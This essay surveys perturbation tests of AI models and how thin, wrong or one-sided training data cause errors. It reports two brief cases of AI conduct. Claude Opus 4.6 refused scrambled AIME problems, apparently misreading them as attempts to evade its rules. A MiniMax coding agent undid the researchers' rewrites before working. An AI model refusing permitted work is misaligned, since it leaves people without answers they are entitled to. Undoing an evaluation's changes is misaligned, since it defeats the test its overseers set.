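A perturbation test starts from problems that a system can already solve, whereas an ARC game tests it on rules it has never met. Researchers change something in the problems that should not matter, such as a name, the layout or an irrelevant detail, and measure how far the score falls. These tests provide some of the best-known evidence that language models don't understand what they are doing, but the most famous of them has not held up well.

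### What makes a perturbation test fair?

Someone who can work out the price of six pens will get the same answer whether the buyer is called Sofia or Tom. If a system gets it right only when the buyer is Sofia, it is probably relying on something other than arithmetic, perhaps a shortcut or a memory of that exact question.

This reasoning works only if the answer stays the same and the new version is as hard as the old one. Working out the cost of 67 pens at $23 takes the same method as six pens at $2, but the multiplication is harder, so a lower score might reflect only weak arithmetic. A sensible reader must also have no good reason to think the change matters. That condition is the hardest to meet, because people rarely mention details for no reason. A reader who looks for a use for every detail may be following the normal rules of conversation.

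### The small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Apple, October 2024) tested 25 language models on altered versions of GSM8K, a public collection of school-level word problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made another set, GSM-NoOp, by adding to each problem a detail that was not supposed to affect the answer.

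In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. When asked how many kiwis he has, some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190 (44 + 58 + 88). Irrelevant details like this cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. The Apple team took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

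*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the experiment in March 2026. Apple had not released the NoOp problems, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant detail for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the resulting questions were usable. Performance on these dropped by almost exactly as much as Apple had reported.

But many of the details were relevant. In one question, officials reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. The replicators had GPT-5.5 label every detail and kept only the 117 questions whose details it judged irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

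The replicators concluded that Apple's observations "no longer describe the current frontier", but their results suggest that ambiguous questions may have caused much of the original drop. They used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published its paper. If that old model also copes with details that are clearly irrelevant, progress in AI can't explain why the drop vanished.

The replication has weaknesses too. With 117 questions and accuracy of about 95 per cent, the standard error is 2 points, so the test could miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points, though not one of 30. Some of GPT-5.5's decisions about which details to reject were also odd. It rejected a detail about last month's price but accepted one about days off in an earlier month. Opus 4.6 did a second, more lenient audit that kept 36 per cent of the details instead of 12, and the drops were again indistinguishable from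 zero. A human audit would still be more convincing, because both auditors were language models. If the same details confuse the auditors and the models taking the test, the audit will remove some of the failures that the test is meant to find.

The replicators also defended the models' mistakes by asking why anyone would mention unusually small fruit if the size didn't matter. That is a weak excuse in the kiwi problem, because a small kiwi still counts as one kiwi.

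Apple's simpler test, which changed only names and numbers, had a different fault. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this left only four of the eight changes significant. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program.

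A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. But the evidence for a general failure of reasoning was much weaker than the headline suggested, and the models that did show a significant drop included small, old ones such as Microsoft's phi-2.

### When is a ten-point drop just chance?

Many tests of mathematical reasoning use the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Suppose that a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind. The standard error of its score on 30 problems is

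$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{30}}\approx 0.055,$$

or about 5.5 percentage points. If the model takes two independent tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between its scores is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 7.7 points. A 10-point drop is therefore only 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in five. For a 5-point drop to reach two standard errors, each test would need almost 300 problems.

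A better design uses the same problems in both versions, so that differences in difficulty between problems cancel out. Only the problems whose results change then help show whether the alteration had an effect. Suppose the model solves 27 of the 30 originals and 24 of the altered versions, losing three problems and gaining none. If the alteration had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all three going the same way would be $2\times(1/2)^3$, or one in four, so even this one-sided result could easily be luck.

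Language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Repeating each problem many times reduces this noise but doesn't add to the number of problems tested. Running 30 problems 16 times each can show convincingly that a change hurts performance on those 30, but the result may not hold for other problems.

### Alice's sisters

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, reported that the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did badly on problems like this. Changing the numbers of brothers and sisters could turn a right answer into a wrong one, even though the problem required the same reasoning.

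The researchers also gave the models control problems with a similar form to rule out the possibility that the models were merely misreading the sentences or numbers. This makes the Alice problems better evidence than the kiwi problem, since they have no extra detail to misinterpret and the answer requires only one step that is easy to miss.

The breakdown was observed in 2024, and the Alice question has been public since then. A current model that answers it correctly may have learned to reason about family relationships, or the question may just have been in its training data.

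### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, interleaved two problems letter by letter, and wrote the text into a grid to be read up one column and down the next. They didn't change the mathematics, and a program could always recover the original text exactly. In nearly every case, they told the model how to undo the scrambling.

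GPT-5.4 lost only 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost up to 54 per cent on average and sometimes scored zero on one kind of scrambling. When the text snaked horizontally through a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent on the 2024 problems and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 16 per cent. When the text ran vertically, Gemini's score fell to 65 per cent and Qwen's to about 1 per cent.

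Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round the model's rules. A refusal is useless to someone who wants an answer, but it is not evidence that the model reasons badly.

The scrambled problems may be harder than the originals. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but copying a long problem out of a zigzag takes time and is easy to get wrong. Decoding is probably harder still for a language model, which receives text as tokens and has to work out which letters each one contains. The models also had a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, and running out counted as a failure. The large drops are good evidence that the weaker models couldn't handle the format, but they don't show how well those models understood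 the mathematics.

To remove the need to decode scrambled text, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. The researchers looked inside some of them and found that the middle and later layers gave 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. So these models have a weakness besides reading scrambled text. It looks more like distraction than a failure to understand any one problem, since the problems were unrelated and the last one was in its normal form.

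### Typos and stray spaces

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied everyday changes, such as the typing mistakes many users make, to widely used tests. They also added extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the question, gave the model a persona, or had GPT-4o rephrase the text. In their checks, which used an AI judge and human experts, 99.8 per cent of the sampled changes preserved all the crucial information.

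The table gives the drop in percentage points for five of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

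Each figure is the drop for the most harmful change in its group, so a typical typo or stray space lowers the score less. Picking the worst of several noisy scores also exaggerates the drop a little, because one of them will usually be low by chance. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score by about 2 per cent. GPT-5 was tested in a setting where it hardly reasons before answering, and it may do much better if it reasoned more.

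Even small drops can matter when companies compare models by fractions of a point. A single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also reported that such changes can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. This sounds alarming, but it depends on how they divide the variance. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

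$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{variance between questions}+\text{average variance within a question},$$

where the last term measures how often different versions of the same question get different results. Suppose a model always answers 98 per cent of the questions correctly, and answers the other 2 per cent correctly in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, so the total variance is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The part within questions is $0.02\times0.25=0.005$, which is just over half. An excellent model can therefore look very brittle on this measure, simply because few questions are always too hard for it.

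The researchers also ran each version only once. Some of the variance they attribute to the wording may be ordinary variation between runs, so they treat their figure as an upper bound.

### Coding agents and equivalent programs

Code suits these tests because programmers can write the same program in many ways. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 54 real software bugs to fix. They then rewrote parts of each project without changing what the program did, for example by renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. To check that the programs still behaved the same way, they applied each type of change to three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before.

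One experiment tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) with two harnesses and two sets of tasks, for a total of 16 set-ups. Each agent worked on the original version of a task 20 times and on 20 rewritten versions once each. The success rate was lower on the rewritten versions in 13 set-ups, by at most 6.7 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in six set-ups, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one significant drop on average.

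The loss was very uneven across tasks. In the worst set-up, Opus 4.5 with the simpler harness, three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the drop, losing almost 40 points each on average. Single tasks are harder to judge, because with 20 runs on each side, only a change of about 25 points or more stands out from the noise. Just 14 of the 432 comparisons stood out, and chance alone could produce that many.

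Rewriting also raised the cost of the agents' work by up to 23 per cent, even when they succeeded. In one failed run, Opus 4.5 searched a project for a word from the fault report and found several useless lines that contained it, which the researchers had planted. These might well have slowed a human programmer too. Some of the rewriting therefore made the tasks slightly harder for anyone, which explains part of the drop. In another run, the MiniMax agent checked the project's history, noticed the strange changes and undid them all before it started.

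### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

That month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the AI company Opper, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single try, 11 correctly chose driving. When he asked each model ten times, only five chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. Only 71.5 per cent of 10,000 human respondents chose driving. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next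 ten runs it made the same argument but recommended walking.

The answer also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials when a short prompt made it set out the situation and the task first. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it chose driving in 0 to 30 per cent of trials, depending on the version.

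GPT-5.2 failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs but chose driving in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, when the question was already famous. In another of Opper's polls, one response included the fact that top models pass the test among its reasons for driving. A correct answer to the original question is now very weak evidence of common sense.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a better way to test it. A model could recommend driving because it has noticed that the car must be there, or because it recommends driving whenever it is unsure. The two differ if the person is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, when walking makes more sense. So the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a tiny edit reverses the sensible answer, and kept only pairs on which human raters clearly agreed. If $p_A$ is how often the model chooses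 the option that respects the hidden requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same option when the requirement is gone, its selectivity is

$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

In July 2026, Opus 4.6 followed the requirement every time it applied, but also 18 per cent of the time when it didn't apply, so its selectivity was about 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their answers also determined which questions stayed in the test. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, at 0.88. Questions like the car wash, in which an object has to be in a particular place, were still the hardest. When the requirement applied, only 47 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers to these questions were right.

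These pairs reveal a fault that an ordinary perturbation test would miss. A system that always recommended driving would give the same answer despite typos, rephrasing and irrelevant details. A model, like the taxi network in Manhattan, has to treat equivalent situations alike and also notice when two situations differ.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open-weight models. Six favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They switched at shorter distances than they did for a trip to a coffee shop, so the need to bring the car had some influence. But a short distance could still outweigh that need, even though the car has to be at the car wash however close it is.

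Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models often fail to use a fact they can supply. They wrote 1,145 questions, each built around an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best but rejected the plan only 54.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. In some failures the model identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway, and in those cases it could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers asked without the misleading set-up. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that a strong model had already got wrong.

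The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5 still miss such requirements. Testing them on the original car-wash puzzle would not settle the question, because the puzzle is too well known.

### Memorised, misread or misunderstood?

A score can fall because the model had memorised the original problem, because it has trouble reading the new format, or because it never understood the problem. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it matters which one lowered the score.

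Models may have memorised GSM8K, the AIME and the coding tasks, since all are public. The best check is to write new problems of the same difficulty in the usual format, because a model that relied on memory should do worse on them. Scrambling an old problem is a poor check, because a model that unscrambles it can then recall the answer. GPT-5.4's small drop on the scrambled AIME shows that it reads awkward text well, but not that it solved the problems without recalling the answers.

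In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the output of programs with 99 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 20 to 24 per cent when the researchers altered the inputs. The weaker DeepSeek-R1 models scored between 38 and 67 per cent and stayed fairly stable. Memorisation could explain this pattern, but a new input can also make a program harder to follow. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the programs take no more steps to work through with the altered inputs.

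A researcher can test whether the format is to blame by asking the model to copy the problem out in normal form without solving it. If the model can't do this, we can't yet judge its mathematics from the failure. If it copies the problem perfectly but still fails to solve it, despite solving the ordinary version, trouble reading the format can't fully explain the failure. An easy question in the same format is a similar check, like the control problems for Alice.

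Pairs like the car wash and the gift card are the most direct test of whether a model has grasped the problem, because only the relevant fact changes and the wording stays almost identical. Asking for that fact separately shows whether the model didn't know it or failed to apply it. The causes can also occur together, just as a student who doesn't understand algebra has more reason to memorise last year's exam.

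### Do stronger models break less?

Leading models have a clear advantage when the change only makes a problem awkward to read and they have time to reason. They lost a few per cent on the scrambled AIME, apart from Claude's refusals, while some open-weight models lost about half their score. A model that can reason at length can restore the text before solving the problem. This may be why GPT-5 did so poorly on typos when it had almost no time to reason.

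The advantage is much less reliable elsewhere. Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of any coding agent in one harness, but the smallest of the four models on the same tasks in the other. GPT-5.2 lost more than the much weaker DeepSeek-R1 models when the inputs to a program changed. Part of the reason is that a model that scores 99 per cent has further to fall than one that scores 40. But the results also mean that a high score on the original test doesn't guarantee that the score will hold when the problem changes.

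Coding agents face harder changes in real projects, where colleagues edit the same files and requirements shift. *SWE-Shift* (October 2026) tested 17 systems, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by changing the project partway through an agent's task. Unlike the changes in a perturbation test, these mattered, and the agents were supposed to respond to them. Agents that succeeded when nothing changed often failed after an update. Some failed to preserve work that was still valid, and others relied on evidence that the update had made out of date.

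## What goes wrong when training data are thin, wrong or one-sided?

The data that trained Bhatia's puzzle network lacked nearly solved boards, but training data can have other faults. They may be too thin to settle a question, as when a fact appears in one document or in none. They may be wrong, so that a network that learns them perfectly learns something false. They may also be accurate but one-sided, with far more successes than failures, for example, or far more Spanish than Catalan. Adding more data of the same kind can fill gaps, but it usually doesn't fix errors or imbalances.

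### Guessing a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as true. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that a base model would make such mistakes even if its training text contained no errors.

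Their argument connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from error-free text and half picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Anyone can use a language model to sort this pile. If there are $|E|$ plausible falsehoods, the sorter accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

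$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is how often the model's own statements are false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of possible true statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often error-free text and the model's own statements pass the sorter's test. It is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text.

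The proof uses a sorter that accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. If the sorter accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, their probabilities add up to more than a tenth, so the model produces falsehoods more than a tenth of the time. If the sorter wrongly rejects a tenth of the error-free text and the model is calibrated, about a tenth of the model's output must be statements the sorter would reject. Nearly all of those will be false, because there are too few true statements for such small probabilities to add up to much. Both kinds of sorting mistake therefore imply false output. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up only half the pile.

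A model can't sort right from wrong for a birthday that never appeared in its training text, because nothing distinguishes the correct date from the other 364. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text states a billion birthdays, and a fifth of these statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If one statement is removed at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the rest of the text doesn't give that birthday. The next birthday statement someone writes should have about the same chance of being about a person whose birthday was never in the training text.

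A base model that states birthdays as readily as its training text does has to guess in those cases, and a guess is right only one time in 365. At least about 20 per cent of its birthdays should therefore be wrong. (The errors concern birthdays that never appeared. The model may have memorised the ones that appeared once.) The exact bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

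where $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, $N$ is the number of training statements, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For a perfectly calibrated model and a billion birthday statements, the guaranteed error rate is about 19 per cent. With a million statements it falls to about 8 per cent, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees nothing. The 20 per cent rule is therefore a good approximation only for facts of a kind that the training text states a very large number of times.

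The argument also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, and that people ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. But its most important assumption is that the base model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues justify this by arguing that if making all the accepted statements more likely, or all of them less likely, would lower the model's training penalty, training should already have done so. OpenAI also found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after further training. A program that looked up a fixed list of facts and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be useless at predicting ordinary text.

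Some hallucinations come from a poor way of working out the answer rather than from thin data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one.

### Tests that reward a guess

Companies train base models further, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods, but the models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more, on average, than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

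They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only when the guess is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the claim about tests in the title when they published the work in *Nature*: *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

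The arithmetic is right, but it explains less than the paper's title suggests. Developers can penalise wrong answers in training even if public tests do not. The 2025 paper proves that guessing raises test scores, but it does not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from training for those scores. Penalties also help only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. In a talk on the paper, co-author Vempala (2025) explained that training destroys this calibration when it treats "I don't know" as an error, so a model may have lost some of that ability by the time anyone tests it. The 20 per cent rule applies to base models, but people mostly use models that have had further training and can often search the web.

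Some researchers consider hallucination unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects this, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. The paper also cites theoretical work on a related trade-off, in which a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that often declines gives up some of that range, which may be sensible for a medical assistant but not for a brainstorming tool.

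A measurement from April 2026 shows that the habit of guessing was still strong. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge. This was the highest score any model had reached. But on nearly nine-tenths of the questions it did not get right, a share known as the hallucination rate, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. It therefore answered a little under 40 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

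This result is what we would expect from the scoring argument, because a model can come top on accuracy while almost never declining to answer. But the test is very hard, since 57 per cent was a record, so the result does not show how often GPT-5.5 was wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI has also released several newer models since.

### A phrase from a misread page

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, although several scientific papers mention it. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them apparently read straight across two columns of print, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other.

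Magazinov suspected that the garbled text had become training data, and that scientists had then copied the phrase from language models that helped them write. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology tested the first part by giving several models passages from the old papers and checking whether they continued with the nonsense phrase. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and Claude 3.5 did, but models older than GPT-3 did not. OpenAI had said that GPT-3 was trained partly on Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, so the team concluded that the error had probably entered there.

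This is good evidence, because a model is unlikely to put those words together by chance, but the team inferred the source from the models' output and what OpenAI had published. The evidence that the phrase passed from the models into the scientific papers is weaker. At least one of the papers dates from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so the phrase may have entered that paper in some other way.

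By the standard of next-token prediction, the models were right to learn the phrase, because "electron microscopy" did follow "vegetative" in the garbled text. New papers containing the phrase may also end up in later training data and make the phrase look more legitimate. In The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), the Queensland team called such errors "digital fossils" and said they were nearly impossible to remove. They can also be hard to find, because the team's method works only for errors that someone has already noticed.

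### When the answer key is wrong

Labelled datasets also contain errors, which affect both training and testing. If 6 per cent of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect system will score only 94 per cent, and a system that has learned to make the labellers' mistakes can score higher.

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, on average, in the test sets of ten widely used collections of pictures, text and sound. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, which people then checked. For ImageNet, the photograph collection on which D'Amour's team had trained its classifiers, their estimate was about 6 per cent. With the labels corrected, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger network ResNet-50 if the originally mislabelled pictures had been only slightly more common. The larger networks had apparently learned more of the systematic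 labelling mistakes, which counted as correct on the original test.

Language tests have the same problem. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, contained an error. Of the virology questions they checked, 57 per cent did. When two models score above 90 per cent on such a test, a gap of a point or two between them may come from errors in the answer key.

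### A missed grasp that looks like a success

A company that builds robots would like to test a sequence of movements without risking the robot. Some video models are meant to make this possible. Given a picture of the scene and the commands for the robot's arms, they generate a video of what should happen next. To check whether these videos are right, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. They then gave seven video models the same opening picture and movements.

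In one example, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the model's video showed it picking the fruit up. The table gives scores out of 100 for five models on one robot, AgiBot's G2. The outcome score measures whether objects ended up in the right state, and the position score measures whether the arms and objects stayed close to their real paths.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, whole recording |
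|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The models followed the arm much better than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the objects' positions. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but an object's path depends on whether the gripper is holding it.

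One-sided data would explain the invented grasp well. If a picture doesn't show clearly whether the gripper will catch the fruit, and most grasps in the training videos succeed, a model's safest prediction is a success. Duan and colleagues tried to guard against this in the data they used to adapt the models to the G2. About 20 per cent of the attempts in those data failed or went badly, so that models could learn what wrong movements lead to instead of linking every movement with success. In the test, about 40 per cent of the attempts were failures.

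But the researchers did not train the same model on different shares of failures, so they can't say how much of the error comes from the imbalance. The scores also count every kind of wrong outcome, such as a video that left a drawer open when the robot had closed it. A model that always showed the attempt succeeding would be right in roughly 60 per cent of the test attempts, yet four of the five models scored between 33 and 42 on the whole recordings. The comparison is rough, because the score can depend on several objects at once, but it suggests that the weaker models had bigger problems than showing too many successes. Their videos became less accurate the longer they ran.

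### Spanish prepositions in Catalan

Spanish puts a preposition before a person who is the direct object of a verb, as in "he visto al profesor" ("I have seen the professor"). Standard Catalan generally doesn't, so the correct form is "he vist el professor". According to Ara's *I have seen the professor* (2026), a team at Pompeu Fabra University led by Thomas Brochhagen tested six models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on 160 sentences covering eight such constructions. Multilingual models made mistakes because of Spanish in 55 per cent of cases and for other reasons in 4 per cent. Models trained on a single language made mistakes in 27 per cent.

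The Spanish text that misled the models was correct Spanish. The two languages are so similar that what a model learns from Spanish usually helps it write Catalan, but where Catalan differs, the very large number of Spanish examples can outweigh the Catalan ones. The sentences were chosen because people often have doubts about them, so 55 per cent is not the general error rate in Catalan. The single-language models probably also differed from the others in ways besides their training languages. Their 27 per cent suggests that removing Spanish text would not eliminate the errors, perhaps because most people who write Catalan also speak Spanish and sometimes make the same mistakes.

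### Hammering a nail with a book

Videos and photographs show hammers driving in nails far more often than books doing so. In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) used such differences to test whether image and video generators have learned why a tool works. For each of 80 tasks, they chose one normal tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that could not. For example, a coin can turn a screw because it has a rigid edge, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Some prompts required the model to predict what would happen, and others described the result it should show.

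The table gives human ratings, in per cent, of how accurately four leading models showed the use of the tool and its result when the prompt did not reveal the outcome.

| Model | Normal tool | Unusual tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-2 (images) | 78 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-Image-1 (images) | 75 | 52 | 48 |
| Veo 3.1 (video) | 80 | 47 | 42 |
| Sora 2 (video) | 72 | 49 | 45 |

A book might bend against a nail instead of driving it in, while the sponge might cut the carrot cleanly. Li, Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had learned familiar combinations, such as a hammer with a nail, as whole visual patterns without learning the properties that make them work. Describing the result in the prompt did little to help. It raised Nano-Banana-2's score for unusual tools from 55 to 60 but lowered Sora 2's from 49 to 46.

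The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training data. Some of the drop also has little to do with physics. Nano-Banana-2's score for including the right objects with the right properties fell from 81 to 60 per cent between normal and unusual tools, nearly as steeply as its score for the interaction. Its visual quality also fell, so unusual scenes were partly harder to draw.

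### What can more data repair?

A missing birthday is the easiest gap to fill, because a model can look it up. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which access to search reduced hallucinations. But the model still has to judge the source. Freethink describes how Google's AI once advised people to put glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a Reddit post. If the search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for guessing.

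Developers can simulate some rare situations. This is easy for the 15 puzzle, because a short program can apply the exact rules and produce as many nearly solved boards as they need. A robot in a kitchen is much harder to simulate. If developers use a video model, the simulation may be least accurate in the rare cases they need it for.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven video models as substitutes for the environments where developers try out robot-control programs. They looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a change to an object's position, angle or size lowered a program's success rate. They compared the video models' results with those from conventional simulators, which use physics written by programmers. On the tasks for two-armed robots, 95.2 per cent of the video models' responses understated the change in success rate. For example, if a program's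 success rate really fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the model might show it falling only from 70 to 50.

The models may have been biased towards success, but a model that ignored where the object was would also show too small a change. Either way, this is a serious fault in a source of training data, because these are the scenes a robot most needs to learn from. Poor simulations can also be hard to spot. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that standard measures of video quality miss the failures that determine whether a robot trained on the videos succeeds. Recording more real failures would be slower and more expensive, but the recordings would be correct.

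Other abilities may leave too little trace in ordinary data for AI systems to learn them. A finished essay rarely shows where its writer noticed that the argument was failing and started again. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that much of the unevenness of AI comes from such hidden processes, including monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy when one fails, continuing to learn, finding new explanations and understanding other people.

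Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write the code for a working board, but none did the whole task reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In the published example, it is White's turn although Black is in check. A chess library that the page had loaded could have caught this. In a separate session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not change its approach even after repeated feedback. All these models have successors, and Mineault and colleagues expected that new models might soon fix this particular fault.

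They also examined how success declines as tasks get longer. If a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, the length of task that it completes 80 per cent of the time should be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

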